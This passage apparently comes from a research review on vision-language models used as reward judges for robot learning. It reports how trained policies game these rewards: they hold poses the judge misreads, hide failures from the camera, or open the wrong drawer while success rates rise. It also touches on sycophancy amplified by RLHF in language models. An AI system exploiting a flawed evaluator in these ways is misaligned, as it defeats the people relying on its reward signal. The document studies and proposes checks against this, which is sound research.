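Lee and colleagues' policies improved at least a little with every reward model, but Gumbsch and colleagues report a case in which the policy learned nothing useful. A simulated arm had to follow the instruction "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg". After every step, Qwen3-VL answered whether the arm had succeeded, and its answers were the only reward during practice. Over five training runs, the reward rose while true success, measured from the simulator, stayed at zero.

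Gumbsch and colleagues also tested the model on clips from three successful demonstrations. Each clip ran from the start of a demonstration to a point before or after the nut was on the peg. The model answered "complete" for 5.3% of the unfinished clips and only 0.6% of the finished ones.

On these numbers, finishing the task reduces the reward. Over 100 steps, an arm that never places the nut earns about 5.3 on average. An arm that places it at step 50 earns about 2.7 before that and 0.3 afterwards, or 3 in total. An arm could earn much more than 5.3 by holding a pose that the model misclassifies as success. The model classifies most clips correctly because it rejects 94.7% of the unfinished ones, but nearly all of the few clips it accepts are also unfinished.

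Gumbsch and colleagues questioned the vision-language model after every step because this makes the problem easier to see. In their other experiments, the model judged only the end of each attempt, and the robot arm still learned poorly from the original instructions.

### SOLE-R1 and the general models

The broadest training comparison is in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026). They trained their own reward model, also based on Qwen3-VL, and tested it against others on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real arm. The arm had two camera views and its own joint readings. It began with random actions and no demonstrations, and its only reward was the model's score.

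SOLE-R1 receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous score. It writes a short description of what has changed and then gives a progress score $p_t$ between −100 and 100. The reward is

$$r_t=\psi\,\mathrm{clip}(p_t,-c,c),$$

where $\psi$ sets the scale and $c$ cuts off extreme scores. The arm earns this amount at every step, so it can collect reward by staying in a well-scored position, as the arm that flipped the Lego brick did. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping but found the simpler reward sufficient.

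The arm reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the reward, on 7 with GPT-5, and on 5 with Gemini. Robometer and RoboReward produced almost no success outside one simulator, even though RoboReward had worked well on Lee and colleagues' real arm. That difference probably arose largely because Lee and colleagues started with a policy that already succeeded in 5% to 10% of attempts, so a score at the end of each attempt could reinforce those successes.

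Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success, the highest progress the model reported during an attempt, with true success according to the simulator. When training with GPT-5 or the Gemini models failed, perceived success was usually high and true success low. When training with SOLE-R1 failed, both were usually low, which means the model correctly rated the attempts as unsuccessful but gave the arm too little guidance to improve.

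They also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and gave each a main type of error:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell the object's state | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Credited something that only looked right | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the video contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
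| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Three kinds of error recurred with every model. First, the models can easily miss brief events because they don't score every moment. If the arm correctly presses a button between two scores and the button looks almost the same afterwards, the progress score stays flat. Second, an object's state can be unclear when only one camera shows it well, as when a part may or may not be fully inserted. SOLE-R1 tends to give low scores in such cases. Third, the models can give credit for appearance, so a gripper next to a handle can earn partial progress although the handle has not moved.

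SOLE-R1 usually gave no more than a moderate score for appearance alone. The general models more often gave scores for complete success, for example by treating a hidden object as lifted or a nearby gripper as grasping. The human raters in 2017 made the same mistake when the gripper was in front of the camera, and the arm exploits it in the same way.

Schroeder and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 attempts came from each model, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the gap between 9% and 35% or more is too large to dismiss. However, they used the same prompt format for every task, and a better prompt might have helped the general models. The real-arm results also come from only one training run per task.

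The researchers repeated the experiments with altered versions of SOLE-R1. For the normal training data, they insert random actions into simulated demonstrations, so that the arm goes wrong and sometimes recovers. They also reverse short segments of real videos, which makes the arm appear to undo its work. When they removed the random actions and kept the reversed segments, policies exploited the reward much more often, by hovering near the object or hiding the failure from the camera. A version without written reasoning instead gave scores that changed too little in response to small but important events, such as the fingers closing, so the arm had too little to learn from.

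### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues' repair leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the sentence it receives. Another copy of the VLM, or a larger version, sees the current instruction, a labeled demonstration and some clips that the instruction led the model to judge wrongly. It proposes a new instruction. The software tries this on clips from three demonstrations and keeps it if it scores better, for 100 rounds. The score for an instruction $p$ is

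$$\text{TNR}(p)+0.01\,\text{TPR}(p),$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. With these weights, accepting one more unfinished clip in 100 costs as much as the model could gain by going from accepting no finished clips to accepting all of them.

For the nut task, the new instruction told the model to check in the last frame that the nut, "a gray circular object", sat fully on top of the peg with no visible gap. The effect on four simulated tasks was as follows:

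| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nut onto peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Can into its place | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Square nut onto peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

Policies trained with the new instructions did better than those trained with the old ones, with success rates up to 40% higher on one set of simulated tasks. On some tasks, they came close to the success rate of policies trained with the simulator's true reward. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, the new instruction gave a success rate 20% higher than the old one after about 100 attempts, averaged over three runs. This was about equal to the rate from training with a hand-written test of success, which checked only whether the gripper, already holding the lid, was within a few centimeters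 of the right position.

The zeros in the last column offer limited reassurance because all the unfinished clips come from the early parts of successful demonstrations. These clips are unlikely to show a dropped can or a nut beside the peg, and an arm in training produces many such failures.

Some of the new instructions also describe the demonstrations instead of the task. One task was to close a box with its cover. In separate searches, the software produced three instructions for this task, and two of them also require the box to be off the table. In another case, the best instruction described a blue stick as red. Gumbsch and colleagues found that different instructions for the same task led to similar success rates, so the model probably doesn't apply the wording literally. But a person reading the instruction can't be sure what the model will reward.

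### Whether false positives are still the worse error

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* concluded in 2024 that false positives harm learning more than false negatives, as Lin and colleagues had found in 2019. Gumbsch and colleagues' results are mostly consistent with this. The new instruction made the model miss almost a third of real successes with the can and over 90% with the square nut, but both policies improved once the false positives were gone.

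The can task also shows that the false positive rate is a poor guide to how much the errors harm training. With the original instruction, the model accepted all finished clips and 26.1% of unfinished ones. Gumbsch and colleagues observed that it often reported success as soon as the arm picked the object up. An arm could then earn full reward every time by lifting the can and holding it until the attempt ended, and would have no reason to place it. If the same number of errors had fallen at random, an arm that placed the can more often would always earn more.

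SOLE-R1's failures came mostly from missed progress, which is evidence that such errors can also keep an arm from learning. The difference is again in how training starts. Schroeder and colleagues' arms had only the model's score, whereas Gumbsch and colleagues' arms also had demonstrations, which gave them rewarded examples from the start. One of Gumbsch and colleagues' two learning methods drew half of every training batch from these demonstrations.

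If the model accepts 6.7% of successes on the square nut task, an arm needs about 15 real successes to earn one reward. An arm that succeeds in 20% of its attempts would need about 75 attempts. An arm that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would need about 15,000, and one that starts with random movements may never earn a reward. The 2024 conclusion therefore holds up well for a policy that already succeeds sometimes. A model that rejects almost everything is safe, but a policy that starts from nothing can't learn from it.

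Neither 2026 experiment varies false positives or missed successes while holding the other fixed, so they don't settle how many missed successes do as much harm as one false positive. Rewriting an instruction changes both error rates at once, and SOLE-R1 differs from GPT-5 in much more than strictness.

### Using the probability behind the answer

When a VLM answers a question, it first assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually keeps only the word. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, keep the probability. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether the statement is true. The reward at time $t$ is

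$$r_t=\log p(\text{"True"}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

The model needs no extra training and no longer has to produce a sensible percentage, which open models do badly. On 497 successful real attempts, the percentages Qwen3-VL gave under Generative Value Learning had a correlation of 0.316 with frame order. The probabilities from the same model reached 0.942, and Robometer, which was built for this purpose, reached 0.858.

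These are correlations with time in successful videos, so they don't show how the method treats failures. Chen and colleagues partly address this by scoring each finished video under the instructions for other tasks, and they report that the score depends on the instruction. They also found that putting the question in a chat format could make the scores much worse. Google's software requires that format, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with this method than with percentages (0.430 against 0.572).

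Chen and colleagues used the probabilities to weight each step of the recorded examples that a policy imitates. The weight is $\exp(\beta(r_t-r_{t-1}))$ up to a fixed maximum, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights differ. With $\beta=1$, a step after which the probability doubles counts twice as much, and a step after which it halves counts half as much. On six real tasks, this improved on ordinary imitation, with the largest gain being from 7 successes in 10 attempts to 10. This is an easy test of the reward because the policy learns from fixed recordings and cannot search for new behavior that raises the score.

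*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy partly on imagined attempts. A world model, a network that generates video of what would follow from the robot's actions, produces 500 attempts per task. A version of Qwen3-VL then judges whether each one succeeded. Of these imagined attempts, the policy trains only on those for which the probability of the answer "yes" is above a threshold $\alpha$. The unmodified VLM was not accurate enough, so Guo and colleagues first trained it on real attempts that people had labeled as successes or failures.

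They report that the threshold greatly reduced false positives. A strict threshold suits this system, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of the 500 imagined attempts show a success. A low threshold might pass 95 of them along with 80 failures, so 54% of the policy's training examples would be good. A high threshold might pass only 60 successes and 4 failures, so 94% would be good. Losing 40 successes matters little because the world model can generate more, whereas a real arm would need more physical attempts to replace them.

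The threshold can't correct errors in the video itself. Guo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded interactions in the world model, 30 of which had succeeded in reality and 20 of which had failed. This table compares a version that had trained on successful demonstrations with one that had also trained on the robot's own attempts, including failures:

| World model's training | Real successes shown as successes | Real failures shown as successes |
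|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the robot's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

A world model trained only on successes generates videos of success for more than half of the failures. Even a perfect reward model would accept those videos, because they show the task done. Training on failures nearly removed the problem but lost two real successes in 30.

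After two rounds, the policy's success rate on five kinds of real task, such as stacking blocks and scooping nuts into a bowl, had risen by 39.2 percentage points. Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 of those points to the imagined attempts. They measured success on the real robot, so false successes in the videos could not have inflated the gains. They don't separate the contribution of the threshold.

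### An open success judge

RoboJev, an open 27-billion-parameter model that Chen released in October 2026, only judges whether an attempt succeeded. It receives ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, then compares the scores for the answers "true" and "false". Chen trained it on 52,598 recorded episodes, including demonstrations and failures by real robots, and added shortened successes and videos paired with the wrong instruction. These additions and some repetition brought the total to 102,172 training examples. Larger models labeled about a fifth of the recorded episodes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had to agree on each of these labels with high confidence, and Chen dropped examples on which Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed.

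RoboJev had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by a type of robot it had trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% with only four frames, and the difference could be due to chance. Models of GPT-6 Astra's generation are much newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which misled Schroeder and colleagues' robot arms, but Chen tested the newer models on finished recordings and did not train a robot with them or with RoboJev.

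RoboJev's balanced accuracy fell to 78.2% on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots not included in its robot training. The model it started from scored 79.4%, so the extra training had not helped on unfamiliar robots. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable there, differing from the actual success rates by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with 3 on the familiar robot. A threshold chosen on one robot may therefore let through far more failures on another.

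Suppose a robot arm in training succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the vision-language model that rewards it is equally accurate on successes and failures. At 95.2% accuracy, 51% of the rewarded attempts would be real successes, and at 78.2% accuracy, only 16% would be.

Some attempts are hard to judge from video. Chen asked one person to label 200 videos published by hobbyists and other users, and the person could not decide on 65 of them. Chen left these out of the accuracy figures, but an arm in training will produce similar ones, and RoboJev will return a probability for each. One model in Liang and colleagues' survey, ProgressLM, can label a question unanswerable, but someone would still have to decide what reward the arm gets in that case. If it gets none, it loses reward for real successes that the camera missed, and if the software discards the attempt, the arm learns nothing from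 it.

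## The robot that learned to open the wrong drawer while its success rate rose

In Gumbsch and colleagues' nut task, the reward rose while true success stayed at zero, so measuring success revealed that training had failed. Rising success is a less reliable sign that training has worked. In *CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, Luo and colleagues trained an arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and it did so more often after training. But it also opened the upper drawer by mistake more often, and this error increased slightly more than success did.

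### The drawer task

The upper drawer is already partly open when a rollout begins. Luo and colleagues sort rollouts into three outcomes, using the exact drawer positions in the simulator. In a success, the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. In a wrong-object failure, the middle drawer ends less than 54 mm open and the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. They count everything else as an "other failure", and most of these attempts make little progress.

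The arm's controller is a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps until a short sequence of movements remains. It had learned from demonstrations, without any reward. Of 512 test rollouts, 17.2% succeeded, 14.1% were wrong-object failures and 68.7% failed in other ways.

Luo and colleagues then trained this policy further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. One training run took 5,040 rollouts, each rewarded at the end. In some runs the reward was the success probability from Robometer, the model that learned partly from comparisons between attempts. In others it was the score from RoboReward-8B, which learned from relabeled and shortened successes. Control runs used a ground-truth reward from the simulator, the fraction of the required 54 mm that the middle drawer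 had opened.

There were five runs with Robometer and five with the ground-truth reward. All began from the same policy but had different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Each finished policy then made 512 test rollouts with the same set of test seeds. The table gives the average change in percentage points:

| Reward during training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
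| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training on Robometer, the arm opened the right drawer in about 27% of attempts and opened only the wrong drawer in about 25%. The 1.6-point change under the ground-truth reward is small enough to be chance.

Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every run with Robometer and by at most 4.1 points in every run with the ground-truth reward. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of those divisions separate the runs completely. If the reward made no difference, the probability of complete separation would be 2/252, or 0.8%. Three more runs with each reward, on a second machine, also separated completely.

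The success rate also hides part of the problem, because a rollout counts as a success even if the arm opens both drawers. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from rollouts in which the arm also pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. With the ground-truth reward, about a quarter of the gain came from such rollouts.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different starting policy and scene arrangement. Training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while the ground-truth reward raised success by 13.3 and left wrong-object failures about the same. They also compared the outcome on each test seed before and after training. Across the five Robometer runs, the arm mostly stopped failing in ways that scored low and started opening one drawer or the other. Of the failures of other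 kinds, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

### An earlier warning about wrong objects

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, had already found this kind of error when they used a smaller version of RoboReward to train a real arm. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The arm's success rate began at 20% and reached 55% with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer, in 20 test attempts each.

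To prevent this, Robometer's training included videos paired with the instruction for a different task and labeled as zero progress. But these pairs were drawn from about a million recordings, so the video and the instruction would often have differed in the action, the objects and the room. A model can learn to reject such pairs without learning to tell one drawer from another in the same cabinet. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

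The published recipe for training with Robometer penalizes the arm at every step, reduces that penalty by the predicted progress, and ends the rollout when the success probability exceeds 0.6. In drawer rollouts from a separate set of experiments, the probability crossed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also crossed earlier in the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in the successes, so opening the wrong drawer could reduce the arm's total penalty.

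### Results on a real arm

Luo and colleagues also tested the policies on a real Franka arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. They did no further training on the real arm. They ran the starting policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on the ground-truth reward, mixing the order of the trials. Each row of the table covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
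|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the ground-truth reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The main measurement, chosen before the first trial, was the difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups. It was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Every Robometer policy made at least 9 such errors in its 40 trials, and no ground-truth policy made more than 5.

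The rise in success after Robometer training is less certain on the real arm, where the 8 additional successes in 120 trials could be chance. These trials are good evidence that the mistake carries over to hardware, but weaker evidence that success and the mistake rise together there.

### How an AUROC of 0.850 hid the problem

Before training a policy on a reward model, researchers commonly check whether the model separates successes from failures. A standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the 512 rollouts of the starting policy, but it was 0.539, barely better than guessing, when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

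Both numbers are correct because AUROC is an average over pairs, each made of one success and one failure. The pairs fall into two groups according to the kind of failure, so the total is a weighted average of the two groups:

$$A_{S,F}=\frac{|W|\,A_{S,W}+|N|\,A_{S,N}}{|W|+|N|}.$$

Here $S$ stands for successes, $F$ for all failures, $W$ for wrong-object failures and $N$ for other failures. $A$ is the AUROC between the two groups in its subscript, and $|W|$ and $|N|$ are the numbers of failures of each kind. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so wrong-object failures have a weight of 72/424, or 0.17. The AUROC was 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures and 0.914 for successes against other failures, so the formula gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850 for successes against all failures.

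The weighting makes the overall AUROC insensitive to the mistake that training increased. If every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, $A_{S,W}$ would have been 0, but the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. In rollouts from the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was 0.372, so a wrong-object failure usually scored higher than a success, yet the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

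Luo and colleagues then changed the instruction and scored the same video frames again. The table shows Robometer's average success probability:

| Instruction | Rollouts that opened the middle drawer | Rollouts that opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The cup instruction reduces the score almost to zero, so the score depends strongly on the kind of task. But when the instruction names the top drawer, opening the middle one still scores higher. RoboReward-8B made the same error.

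The other common check is whether success rises during training, and here it did. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance, which supports checking accuracy first. But they measured performance by success rate, which would not reveal a mistake that grew at the same time. A correlation across models also doesn't guarantee that a particular accurate model will produce a good policy. Luo and colleagues cite Fluri and colleagues (2025), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, for the more general point that a reward model can have a low prediction error and still lead to high regret, which means that the trained policy falls far short of the best possible one.

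### How training reweights old rollouts

The explanation uses the rule from the earlier example of the odd gripper pose, that training multiplies the share of each rollout by an amount that depends on its reward. The rule follows from a common way of describing training, in which the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, where KL is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's rollouts. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_0$, and a small $\beta$ lets the reward dominate.

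Suppose the best policy produces two rollouts, $a$ and $b$, and we move a tiny amount of probability from $a$ to $b$. The average reward changes in proportion to $r(b)-r(a)$. The penalty changes in proportion to $\beta$ times the difference between $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for $b$ and for $a$. If these changes were unequal, moving probability one way or the other would improve the policy, so at the optimum they must be equal:

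$$\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}-\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}=\frac{r(b)-r(a)}{\beta}.$$

This holds for every pair of rollouts only if each rollout's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The drawer policy's starting rates show the effect. Assume that successes and wrong-object failures both score 0.7, that other failures score 0.2, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The multipliers are $e^{1.4}\approx 4.06$ for the first two outcomes and $e^{0.4}\approx 1.49$ for the third:

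- Successes: 17.2 × 4.06 ≈ 69.8
- Wrong-object failures: 14.1 × 4.06 ≈ 57.2
- Other failures: 68.7 × 1.49 ≈ 102.5

Dividing each by the total of 229.4 gives about 30%, 25% and 45%. Successes and wrong-drawer openings have both almost doubled. If opening the wrong drawer had scored 0.2, like the other failures, success would have risen to 36% and wrong-drawer openings would have fallen to 11%.

The next table extends the example to smaller values of $\beta$, which stand for stronger training. Each cell gives successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, in that order. In the last column, wrong-object failures score 0.8 and everything else stays the same.

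| $\beta$ | Wrong drawer scores 0.7 | Wrong drawer scores 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17%, 14%, 69% | 17%, 14%, 69% |
| 0.5 | 30%, 25%, 45% | 29%, 29%, 42% |
| 0.2 | 47%, 38%, 15% | 37%, 50%, 12% |
| 0.05 | 55%, 45%, 0% | 14%, 86%, 0% |

When the right and wrong drawers score equally, success levels off at 55%, the initial share of successes among attempts that opened a drawer. When the wrong drawer scores slightly higher, success rises at first and then collapses. Someone who stopped training at $\beta=0.2$ would see a success rate more than twice the original.

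Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse in a more restricted experiment. They froze the network and trained only a selector that chose its starting input from 24 fixed sequences of random numbers. In one drawer run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 in 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4, so checking the success rate would have revealed the problem.

For weak training there is a simpler rule. When $r/\beta$ is small, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1+r/\beta$, so an outcome's share becomes about

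$$p_0\left(1+\frac{\bar r_{\text{outcome}}-\bar r_{\text{all}}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is its starting share and the two $\bar r$ are average rewards. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of all the starting policy's rollouts, and it doesn't have to outscore success. For the drawer policy, Robometer's averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall.

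Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that learn from human ratings. Sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, increases under weak training if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The paper also shows that averages can mislead when training is strong, because a few very high scores then outweigh everything else. Suppose nine in ten attempts of some faulty kind score 0 and the tenth scores 1, while all other behavior scores 0.3. The faulty kind averages 0.1, and with $\beta=1$ it becomes rarer. With $\beta=0.1$, the average multiplier is about 2,200 for the faulty kind and 20 for the rest, so the faulty kind comes to dominate.

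PPO doesn't use this formula, so Luo and colleagues tested how well it describes real training. They reweighted the starting policy's 512 rollouts, choosing $\beta$ so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2, so the formula came close on success but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures. One reason may be that the formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing movements occur, whereas training also produces new ones.

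### Predicting the mistake before training

Explaining a known result is easier than predicting one, so Luo and colleagues made predictions for another task before training on it. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. Stacking the decoy properly counted as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by position instead of color.

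With a decoy of nearly the same red, Robometer's scores also depended more on position than on the cube:

| Cube stacked | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Training should therefore teach the arm to take whatever stands in the second position. Luo and colleagues predicted more wrong-object stacks only if the decoy stood there. The table gives the results of three Robometer runs for each arrangement:

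| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, training on both a near-red and a blue decoy | no increase | 18% → 0% |

Success rose to 84% or more in the two arrangements where wrong-object stacks did not increase. Training on the ground-truth reward eliminated these stacks in all three arrangements, including the one where Robometer more than tripled them.

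These results strongly support the theory, but applying it required knowledge of the policy. In the second arrangement, stacks with the decoy scored 0.52, above the average rollout's 0.34, so the rule used for the drawers would have predicted more of them, but their rate fell to zero. Luo and colleagues instead compared the decoy's score with the target's, because the policy was choosing between two positions, and more stacks from one meant fewer from the other.

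For the third arrangement, Luo and colleagues also had to assume that the policy makes one choice of position for both decoy colors. They correctly predicted that the target would gain with both. Applying the formula separately to each color would have wrongly predicted, from the same scores, that the arm would turn away from the target when the decoy was near-red. A correct prediction therefore requires knowing which behaviors compete.

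Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that researchers can run before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the wrong-object failures, score every attempt with the reward model, and compare the average score of those failures with that of the attempts they compete with. The check correctly predicted whether Robometer or RoboReward would increase the mistake in all nine studies they applied it to, although they made two of the predictions after training. It takes between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person would have to label the attempts from video. When Luo and colleagues scored the starting policy's 120 trials on the Franka arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and all trials averaged 0.10, so the check gave a warning there too.

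### Putting the other objects back

The reward model gives credit for moving a drawer that the instruction doesn't mention, so Luo and colleagues removed the evidence that this drawer had moved. After each simulated rollout, the software restores the stored state for each of the eight frames, moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the image again. The arm and the named object stay where they were in that frame. Robometer then scores the edited frames with the original instruction.

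A rollout that opened the upper drawer now shows an arm moving in front of a cabinet whose drawers haven't changed. The average score for these rollouts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average, while the score for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Three training runs on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the ground-truth reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the increase, three new runs ended with no wrong-object stacks and a success rate of 82%, up from 19%. On the Franka arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training.

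Redrawing the frames could have changed the scores for some unrelated reason. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues also trained on frames they had redrawn without moving anything back, and the mistake increased as before.

Several simpler repairs failed. Stopping training earlier only limited the increase in wrong-object failures, which had grown at every checkpoint. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the ranking worse, as the changed-instruction scores suggested it would. Withholding reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved more than 1 mm penalized 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, because the robot had also nudged another drawer. Training with that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 rollouts.

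A small classifier trained on 384 correctly labeled simulated rollouts raised success by 15.8 points from the second starting policy, without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by the score from Robometer, a large reward model, gave no measurable improvement. But the classifier works only for this one task, a limitation that general reward models are meant to remove.

The re-rendered reward needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore any moment of a rollout and move objects independently. Editing a real camera image this way would require another method of removing objects or reconstructing the scene. On the Franka arm, Luo and colleagues tested only policies they had trained in simulation.

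Resetting the scene also hides damage. If the arm knocks over a vase while opening the middle drawer, the edited frames show the vase standing, and the rollout gets as high a score as a careful one. The instruction must also name everything that matters. If it doesn't mention a box that the arm must move aside to reach the drawer, the arm would appear to pass through the box in the edited frames, and Robometer might score that image unpredictably. Neither problem arose with the cabinet or the cubes, and Luo and colleagues don't test scenes where they would.

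### Limits and independent evidence

The full training experiments cover two simulated tasks, and the real trials cover only the drawers. Most comparisons have three to five runs per reward. The tasks also depend on telling one drawer from another or one red cube from a slightly different one, which Luo and colleagues note is a known weakness of vision-language models. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of how often the problem would occur in ordinary tasks, where the objects may differ more.

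Every reward model stayed fixed during training. In a system such as Zhang and colleagues' EvoHIL, where a person corrects the reward model as the arm practices, wrong-drawer rollouts would enter the model's training set as failures, and the mistake might stop earning reward. The two large models in the drawer experiments were Robometer and RoboReward-8B. RoboJev and the latest general models might distinguish the drawers better, and the check would be an easy way to find out.

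No independent replication or published criticism of the experiments seems to have appeared yet. In their survey of 114 reward methods, Liang and colleagues cite the rise in both success and wrong-object failures. They also cite a real-robot study by Tian and colleagues, who found that learned reward models gave too much reward to behavior that human evaluators rejected, which was unsafe or only looked like the task. That finding supports the general concern but doesn't test the reweighting explanation.

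The check before training also works only for mistakes that someone has thought to define and that the starting policy already makes. If a mistake never occurs in 512 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and there would be no examples of it to score.
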